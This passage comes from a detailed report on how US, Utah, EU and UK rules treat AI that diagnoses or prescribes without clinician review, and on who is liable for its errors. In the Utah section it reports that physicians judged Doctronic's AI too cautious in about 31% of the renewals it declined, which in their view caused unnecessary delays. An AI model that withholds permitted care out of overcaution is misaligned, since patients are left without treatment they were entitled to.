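DHInsights quotes the paper's suggestion for deciding whether the software is good enough, which is to compare it with a panel of qualified clinicians "whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care". This is a practical test, although a panel can be wrong. Lenz points out that the paper does not explain how makers should write the design requirements from which they derive a passing score.

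The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The trade is riskier for diagnosis than it may look, because missed cases can take years to be discovered.

It is also unclear whether the FDA's current legal powers allow all this, and its page leaves the question open. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. A device that practises medicine would not clearly fall under either the FDA or the state medical boards, so each could claim that the other was responsible.

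In its reply to the FDA, the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation, which seems similar to the FDA's own plan. But at its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not "an autonomous decision-maker". That principle would rule out the fully autonomous functions that the FDA's scale includes. The AMA has an interest in the outcome, as developers do, because it represents the profession whose work these functions would take over.

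The FDA stopped accepting comments on 19 October. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments and plans to develop policy. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance on generative AI in general and on particular topics. As of early November 2026, the FDA had only consulted on the competency approach.

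Some generative AI products have begun to reach patients. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a pilot in which the FDA lets Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind supply products without the usual marketing authorisation if they send the agency performance data. Critics object that the companies largely set their own safety limits. All four work mainly in chronic disease or mental health, so the pilot may be more about managing known illnesses than diagnosing new ones.

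The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to two generative programs that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. The status gives a maker closer contact with the agency during development but does not permit it to sell the program. With both programs, a physician finalizes the report.

### Utah's pilots: renewing prescriptions

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the state's licensing division can together suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes pilots that renew prescriptions from those that diagnose and treat, a distinction news coverage often blurs.

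| Pilot | What the AI diagnoses | What the AI prescribes or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | No new condition, but it checks for side effects and changes in health | Renewals for chronic conditions |
| August AI | No new condition, but it screens for drug interactions and suicidality | Renewals for stable adults |
| Legion Health | No new condition, but it screens for suicidality and mania | Renewals of psychiatric medicines |
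| Nolla Health | Mild to moderate acne | New prescriptions for eight creams and gels |
| Expect Fitness | Pelvic floor disorders, from a questionnaire | Home exercise plans |

Doctronic, the first of these, may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Over the pilot's three phases, a physician first approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then reviews renewals soon after the AI has issued them, and finally checks only a random sample.

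In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that nobody had consulted the board, and warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused a day later, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every decision. This answers the board's worry about the first phase, but not about the later phases, which are the reason for the pilot.

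Physicians still approved every prescription renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It did not recommend renewal in the other 28%, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of these. Out of 1,000 requests, that would be about 65 recommended renewals that physicians did not endorse and 87 delays they considered unnecessary.

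Doctronic's 91% would not meet the other pilots' terms. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health to reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. The State of Utah defended Doctronic to the medical board, saying that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other and that most disagreements carried mild risk.

If that is right, the stricter thresholds may be hard to meet honestly. If a system agrees with each of two physicians on 98% of yes-or-no decisions, the physicians must agree with each other on at least 96%. If they agree on only 91%, the system can't reach 98% with both. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation before deciding could still agree with it 98% of the time, but some of that agreement would be due to automation bias. A better test would have physicians decide before seeing the AI's answer.

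The office has since tightened the conditions for Doctronic's second phase. Doctronic could originally have applied after 250 renewals in total. It now needs 250 for each group of medicines, so it cannot use renewals of common, safe drugs to qualify riskier ones. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list. Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error would only rule out a serious error rate above about 1.2%.

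Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision by the office.

### Utah's pilots: diagnosing acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, comes closer to autonomous diagnosis. Adults in Utah photograph their faces and fill in a medical history. The software diagnoses them by grading their acne, then chooses a treatment and writes the prescription. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

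The office's rules for the pilot set three stages:

1. Two independent physicians licensed in Utah approve every prescription before it goes out. This lasts for at least four weeks and 100 patients.
2. The AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them weekly. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) puts this stage at 400 patients, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* at about 500.
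3. A physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

Clinicians supervise the AI in the first stage. From the second stage onwards, the AI works autonomously and its decisions are reviewed afterwards. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians and no case in which the software missed a rule that should have stopped it. A serious adverse event returns the pilot to full review.

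The first 100 patients are too few to prove much. If physicians agreed with the AI on 95 of them, the true agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. If the software missed no stopping rule, the true rate of such misses could still be 3%. Nolla claims that clinicians approved more than 97% of its prescriptions, according to Digital Trends, and its medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

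Acne is a sensible place to start, because the usual side effects of these creams are redness, dryness and peeling. The main diagnostic risks are that the AI mistakes a similar rash, such as rosacea, for acne, or that a patient gives a wrong answer about pregnancy. A good result would be little evidence that AI can safely diagnose chest pain, where a mistake can kill within hours.

The Expect Fitness pilot also involves diagnosis, although it gets less attention. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the software assigns diagnosis codes from a patient's questionnaire and uses them to draft exercises. Physical therapists review the plans at first. If a code is wrong, a woman could be given exercises when she needs an examination.

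Utah can suspend only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on federal regulators not intervening, and that policy could change.

### Europe: certification and human oversight

In the European Union, notified bodies, which are private certifiers appointed by governments, assess most diagnostic software before sale. The rules sort devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs a diagnosis is normally at least class IIa, or class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient. ChestLink, the program that reports only normal chest X-rays, received a class IIb certificate in 2022. Vara received certification for normal mammograms in September 2026.

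A certificate lets a company sell the product for its stated purpose across the EU, but hospitals don't have to use the product without a radiologist. National laws on medical practice and radiation still apply, so a program may be certified to work alone in a country where the law requires a radiologist to read the film.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software that a notified body has to assess. Makers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. The hospital must assign the oversight to someone competent.

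The Act does not require a person to approve each result, so its oversight duty does not rule out autonomous diagnosis. It adjusts oversight to the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. Lawmakers did require individual checks for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where two people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act contains no such rule for diagnosis. A hospital could probably meet the duty by auditing X-rays the software has cleared and keeping the power to switch it off, though no court has yet tested that reading.

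The EU has postponed the duty for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, the medical device rules remain the main European control on these products.

### The United Kingdom: radiation and data protection

British law treats X-rays differently from photographs because X-rays carry a small risk of cancer. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 allow an exposure only if its expected benefit justifies the risk, and an X-ray has no benefit if nobody evaluates it. The regulations therefore require the hospital to record a clinical evaluation of every exposure, made by a trained person whom the employer has authorised for the task. Software can't hold that role, so a human has to take responsibility for each report even if a program has already classed the X-ray as normal.

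The rule applies to chest X-rays, mammograms and CT scans but not to retinal photographs, which involve no ionising radiation. Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme has used software to clear photographs that show no disease since about 2011. So in Britain, whether AI may clear an image alone can depend more on whether the imaging uses ionising radiation than on how accurate the software is.

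Data protection law sets a second limit on every kind of test. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The UK loosened its version in 2025 but kept strict conditions for decisions that use health data. In most cases, a clinic needs the patient's explicit consent or a specific legal basis in the public interest. It also has to tell patients about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

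The legal position depends heavily on what counts as a decision. If software reports a normal retina and a family doctor then decides what to do, the clinic could argue that a human made the decision, but that argument is weak if the doctor always follows the report. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can be an automated decision when the recipient relies on it heavily. The test in British law is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement", so a doctor who clicks "approve" on every result without looking may not be enough.

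### Who pays for a diagnosis without a doctor?

A legal device may go unused if nobody pays for it. American clinics can bill for autonomous retinal imaging because it has its own billing code, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has set a national rate for it since 2022. Many insurers also rate clinics by the share of diabetic patients who have had an eye examination, and an AI reading counts towards the most common measure, HEDIS.

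A billing code doesn't guarantee a profit. Suppose a camera and its upkeep cost a clinic $9,000 a year, each test costs $25 in staff time and software fees, and insurers pay $45 per test. The clinic then gains $20 per test and breaks even at 450 tests a year. If insurers don't pay for a third of the tests, the average payment falls to $30 and the clinic needs 1,800 tests to break even. If they don't pay for half, it loses an average of $2.50 per test. A large clinic could afford the device in the first two cases, but a small rural one, whose patients may live furthest from an eye specialist, might not do enough tests to afford it in either.

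The way radiology is paid for in the United States discourages autonomous AI. Medicare pays one fee for taking an X-ray and another for a physician's interpretation. If software cleared a normal X-ray without a physician, nobody could claim the second fee, so a radiology practice would lose income on the X-rays that are quickest to read. A radiologist who approves the software's draft can still claim it, so the fee favours clinician-supervised AI even where review adds little. In a service such as the NHS, which mostly pays radiologists a salary, clearing X-rays without a radiologist saves staff time, so the incentive favours autonomous AI.

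Nolla avoids insurers by charging patients about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. But Utah requires it to give patients free access to a human clinician at any hour. A single consultation could cost the company more than a patient pays in a year, so Nolla saves money whenever the AI handles a case alone. Utah's AI office writes its agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less", which is hard to achieve with a flat fee. The monthly reports on how often the AI passes patients to a clinician therefore deserve as much attention as how often it agrees with physicians.

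## Who is accountable when an unsupervised diagnosis is wrong?

If an AI system misses a cancer on a scan that no clinician has read, the patient will probably sue the hospital or clinic that relied on the system, the company that made it, or both. Whether either has to pay depends on why the system missed the cancer, and in many cases neither may have to. Nash and colleagues note that there is no established framework for errors made by AI.

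Legal liability, the obligation to compensate a patient for harm, is only one kind of accountability. Clinicians must also meet the professional standards of their licensing board, which can discipline a careless doctor even if no patient was harmed. And whoever treats the patient should explain the error to her and try to correct it, whether or not anyone was at fault. An AI company can pay compensation, but it has no medical licence that a board could revoke, and it usually doesn't know who the patient is, so it can't explain the error to her.

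### What a patient has to prove

Most malpractice claims are for negligence. As Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), American and German law both require the patient to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A wrong diagnosis alone doesn't prove a breach, because careful radiologists also miss tumours. The test is whether a reasonably careful colleague could have made the same decision in the same circumstances.

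Jurors find it hard to judge a missed tumour fairly once they know where it is. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that it is difficult to excuse a radiologist for missing something jurors can now see themselves.

A patient can lose a claim against a clearly careless doctor if they can't prove that the carelessness caused the harm. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly dismissed a lump as harmless, and the delay in treatment cut the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The patient lost because, with a 42% chance, he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Some American states would instead compensate him for the lost chance, for example by awarding 17% of the full damages.

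Product liability depends on the condition of the product rather than on anyone's conduct. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In the United States, the defect can be a manufacturing error, a flawed design or a missing warning. For a design defect, many states also expect the patient to show that a safer design was feasible. Patients face a further obstacle because American courts have not always treated software as a product.

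A missed cancer is weak evidence of a defect. A program whose maker states a sensitivity of 90% will miss 10 of every 100 cancers when it works as described. The patient needs further evidence, such as unusually poor results on the clinic's equipment. In the Swiss comparison of mammography machines, for example, the program missed a much larger share of cancers on the Philips machine than on the others. A woman whose cancer it missed on that machine could argue that the maker should have warned of the problem, or that the hospital should have tested the program on its own machine before using it.

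She would also have to show that a properly adjusted program would have found her cancer. An expert can test this by rerunning the same program on the stored image with a lower threshold, which recovered some of the missed cancers in the Swiss study. Nobody can repeat a radiologist's reading this way. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, argues that causation is hard to establish because nobody can see how such programs reach their results, but the test doesn't require seeing this. It is possible only if the hospital has kept the image and the maker has kept the old version of the software.

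Many patients with missed cancers will have no claim, because their cancers are among the 10% that everyone expected the program to miss and nobody was careless. The same is true of many cancers that radiologists miss, but a company or health service that clears millions of scans can predict roughly how many cancers it will miss. It could set aside money to compensate those patients without requiring proof of fault.

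### One missed cancer in three arrangements

Suppose a 62-year-old man who smokes has a chest X-ray because of a cough. The X-ray shows a small, faint lung tumour, but the software classes the image as normal. Fourteen months later, a CT scan shows that the cancer has spread.

In the first arrangement, a radiologist looked at the film and approved the software's draft report. She had the best chance of preventing the error, because she could see the film and the doctor's request, which mentioned the cough. The man will probably sue her and the hospital that employs her, and the hospital or its insurer will usually pay. His lawyer will ask whether a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour. He is less likely to sue the software's maker, because it can point out that it sold the software as an aid to a radiologist who made the final decision.

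In the second arrangement, the hospital's policy was to report every film below a certain score as normal without a radiologist reading it. The hospital could have chosen a more cautious threshold, audited more of the cleared films, or excluded smokers with a cough from automatic clearing, so it is the most likely defendant, perhaps alongside the AI's maker. The family doctor could also be sued for accepting the normal report and not ordering a CT scan.

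Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence (vicarious liability). *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) describes a proposal to treat an autonomous system like an employee for this purpose, but it is unclear what it would mean for software to be negligent. Another proposal is a duty of safe care that the hospital can't delegate to a machine. Under existing law, a patient's simplest argument is probably that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, configuring or monitoring the software.

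In the third arrangement, a small clinic without a radiologist used a device authorised to report chest X-rays without a clinician's review. The nurse who took the film wasn't trained to interpret it, so the maker had by far the best chance of preventing the miss. The man will probably sue both the maker and the clinic. The clinic has a good defence if it followed the instructions, but a much weaker one if the device was meant only for people without symptoms, because he had a cough. The clinic also remains responsible for how it handled the cough.

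### Who should carry the liability?

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants developers of autonomous diagnostic systems to be liable for misdiagnoses that result directly from their systems, because it believes liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and reduce them. Under its policy, reprinted in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), developers should also carry insurance and accept this liability in their contracts with users. A hospital or insurer that forces doctors to use a system, and thereby prevents them from reducing its risks, would be liable too.

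These rules would protect the AMA's own members, but the argument about who can reduce the risk is sound for a device like the one in the small clinic. It is less clear how the policy applies when a doctor has approved the result. The AMA's billing taxonomy counts some systems whose results a doctor approves as autonomous, and their developers could reasonably object to being liable for a mistake that the doctor should have caught.

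At least one developer, Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, states in its *Company Overview* that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". According to *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions*, the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his co-authors hold that the developer is at fault if the provider used the software properly, but that the clinician is at fault if the software only assisted the clinician.

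The company's short statement does not make clear whether "performance" means every missed case or only a failure to reach the advertised accuracy. The difference matters because IDx-DR missed about one in eight patients with disease in its trial. Suppose a maker sells 10,000 tests, 1,000 of the patients have the disease, and the software misses 130 of them. If one in 1,000 missed patients wins $300,000, compensation costs the maker about $4 per test. If one in 100 does, the cost is about $39 per test. The lower figure is more plausible for diabetic eye disease than for cancer, because diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly.

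By contrast, most instructions for radiology software make the professional who uses the product responsible for all resulting decisions, according to Nash and colleagues, who find it hard to see how this could apply to autonomous AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American licensing boards, also said in its 2024 guidance that physicians who choose to use AI remain responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. A doctor can examine the patient and notice that a result doesn't fit, and a board can discipline a doctor but not a program. These are good reasons to hold doctors responsible for results they can check, but not to blame a family doctor for missing a finding that only a specialist could have seen.

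Others would hold the hospital accountable for the systems it deploys. It chooses the product, can monitor the results, and can usually afford to pay compensation. Iong warns that this could discourage hospitals from using innovative AI or lead them to spend too much on monitoring. A hospital can reduce that problem by buying only from makers that agree to reimburse it for errors the software causes. The patient could then sue the hospital without first having to find out whose mistake it was.

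Doctors are divided on who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA can require a maker to test and monitor its product, but American courts decide who must compensate a patient, mostly under state law.

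Stricter federal review could protect makers from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that approval through the FDA's most demanding route blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. The FDA authorized IDx-DR and later retinal devices through less demanding routes, so their makers probably can't rely on that ruling.

### Radiologists who disagree with AI

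Most malpractice cases end in private settlements, so researchers have used mock jurors to study how AI affects a radiologist's liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of the experiment's two hypothetical cases, a radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed.

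| What participants were told | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The small difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, so the radiologist gained little or nothing from the AI's agreement. The AI's disagreement clearly counted against her. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to see AI as infallible and become more forgiving when they learn it isn't. The error rate in the third row was the share of the AI's negative results that were wrong. If that share was low, it may also have persuaded participants that it was reasonable to trust a negative result.

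In a later experiment by the same group, the AI always found the bleeding and the radiologist always missed it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. This fell to 53% if she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. The press release describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side against her after a single reading, but the increase from 53% to nearly 75% is about 40%. Reading twice may protect radiologists in court, but a hospital that bought the AI to save time may not allow it.

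Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. Their hypothetical case involved a chemotherapy dose rather than a diagnosis. A doctor gave either a standard or a non-standard dose, which either matched or went against the AI's recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 (least reasonable) to 7. The table groups their ratings by the dose the patient received.

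| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious typo on a seven-point scale.) In all six comparisons, participants found the same treatment more reasonable if it matched the AI's recommendation, although two of the differences could be due to chance. The effect was modest, and every average was above the middle of the scale. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, which might weaken or strengthen the effect.

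Some hospitals' rules create a similar incentive. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes how a hospital in Shenzhen divides responsibility for AI errors. A clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for the harm. If both the AI and the clinician were wrong, a panel decides how to share the blame. A doctor who is unsure therefore takes less personal risk by agreeing with the AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-jury studies, expects such pressures to lead radiologists to order more follow-up tests, at the patient's expense.

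None of these experiments shows how a jury would treat a company or hospital when no clinician had looked at the scan. Emanuel told Southwick that people tend to forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. If he is right, autonomous AI could cost more in damages than doctors do even if it makes fewer errors.

### A signature without time to check

Requiring a radiologist's signature can shift blame for the software's errors to someone who has no real chance to catch them. Suppose a program drafts normal chest X-ray reports and 1 in 400 contains a significant miss, as in the NHS trial. A radiologist who approves 80 an hour has 45 seconds for each and faces one such miss every five hours. If the hospital raises the target to 240 an hour, she has 15 seconds for each and faces three misses every five hours. Automation bias makes her even more likely to approve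 them.

Courts generally expect the same care from a radiologist however many films are waiting. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* described a milder form of the problem. They accepted responsibility for the final decision but pointed out that they don't control how the AI works. One wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought this unlikely.

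The objection is strongest against signatures that are only a formality. A radiologist with enough time can catch some errors, and the patient knows whom to ask about the result. The hospital could therefore record how long each approval takes and limit how many a radiologist may sign in an hour. If it set a target that left radiologists no time to review each case, a court could hold the hospital negligent. If a hospital will not pay for that time, it would be more honest to call the system autonomous and accept liability for it.

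### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by then. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server. The maker is liable for injury caused by a defect even if it took all reasonable care.

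A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how the product is likely to be used and whether it continues to learn after sale. A maker can't escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared only after sale if an update under its control caused the defect.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for her type of scanner. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If proof remains excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the maker then has to disprove it.

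The directive would matter most to the man with lung cancer in the third arrangement, where there is no radiologist to sue. It could also help him in the first, because the maker can't reduce its liability to him by showing that the radiologist was also careless, although it may later ask her hospital to contribute. The maker also can't use its instructions or contracts to exclude that liability. But the directive doesn't make every missed tumour a defect, and a court could still decide that patients are entitled to expect only the accuracy the maker promised.

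The directive doesn't cover a hospital that merely uses the software, so claims against hospitals still depend on national law. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to help patients prove how an AI had harmed them, but Iong notes that the EU has withdrawn the proposal.

### Early disputes

Lawsuits over a new technology usually begin several years after its introduction. Berlin found that in the Chicago area the first suit over an ultrasound scan came more than ten years after the technique was introduced, compared with eight years for CT and four for MRI. In April 2026, Nash and colleagues still expected future court rulings to clarify who is liable for AI errors. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on Britain and Ireland, observed that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

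*Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* analyses 17 Chinese disputes over AI-assisted diagnosis of children. It attributes seven to defects in the algorithm and seven to improper use by hospitals or doctors. The researchers judged that the wrong party was held liable in 11 of the 17, sometimes the hospital for an algorithm's defect and sometimes the developer for the hospital's mistake. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many of the disputes involved a misdiagnosis, so its counts are unreliable. Still, the disputes suggest that it is hard in practice to work out who caused an AI error, even when a clinician was involved.

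### What patients want and need to know

Patients seem much more comfortable with AI that assists a doctor than with AI that acts alone. Nash and colleagues report a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. They attribute the survey to the Royal College of Radiologists but cite an article in an American journal, so it is unclear who answered. The patients in the prostate cancer study also wanted an identifiable doctor to be responsible, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it."

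People's answers to surveys about autonomous AI may depend on the alternative they have in mind. Someone who rejects it may be assuming that a radiologist is available immediately. The same person may well accept it if the choice is between an AI result today and a radiologist's report in a month, or between an AI test and no test.

To make that choice, a patient needs to know that no clinician will look at her images, which diseases the software checks for, how often it misses them, and how long she would have to wait for a human reading. She doesn't need to understand how the software works. In its policy, the AMA asks for disclosure when AI affects a medical decision, and would let patients request a further review by a licensed clinician. Nash and colleagues suggest labelling AI-generated reports and letting patients opt out. The right to opt out is of little value if the wait for a human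 reading is too long for anyone to accept.

Patients who consent to an AI reading don't give up their right to careful treatment. In Britain, for example, a clinic can't use a consent form to exclude liability for injury caused by its negligence.

After an error, somebody also has to tell the patient. Since 2014, English healthcare providers have had a legal duty of candour, which requires them to inform patients about incidents that caused significant harm, apologise, and share what they find out. With autonomous AI, the maker and the clinic may each have only part of the information needed to do this. The maker may discover that a version of its software misses a certain kind of tumour without knowing which patients had one, while the clinic knows its patients but hasn't heard about the fault. Their contract should therefore require the maker to report such faults promptly and the clinic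 to trace the patients affected.

An autonomous AI's past errors can also be easier to correct than a careless radiologist's. If the clinic has kept its images, it can run the corrected software on every scan that the faulty version cleared and call back the patients whose results change. A hospital that discovers a careless radiologist has to pay other radiologists to reread thousands of old scans.
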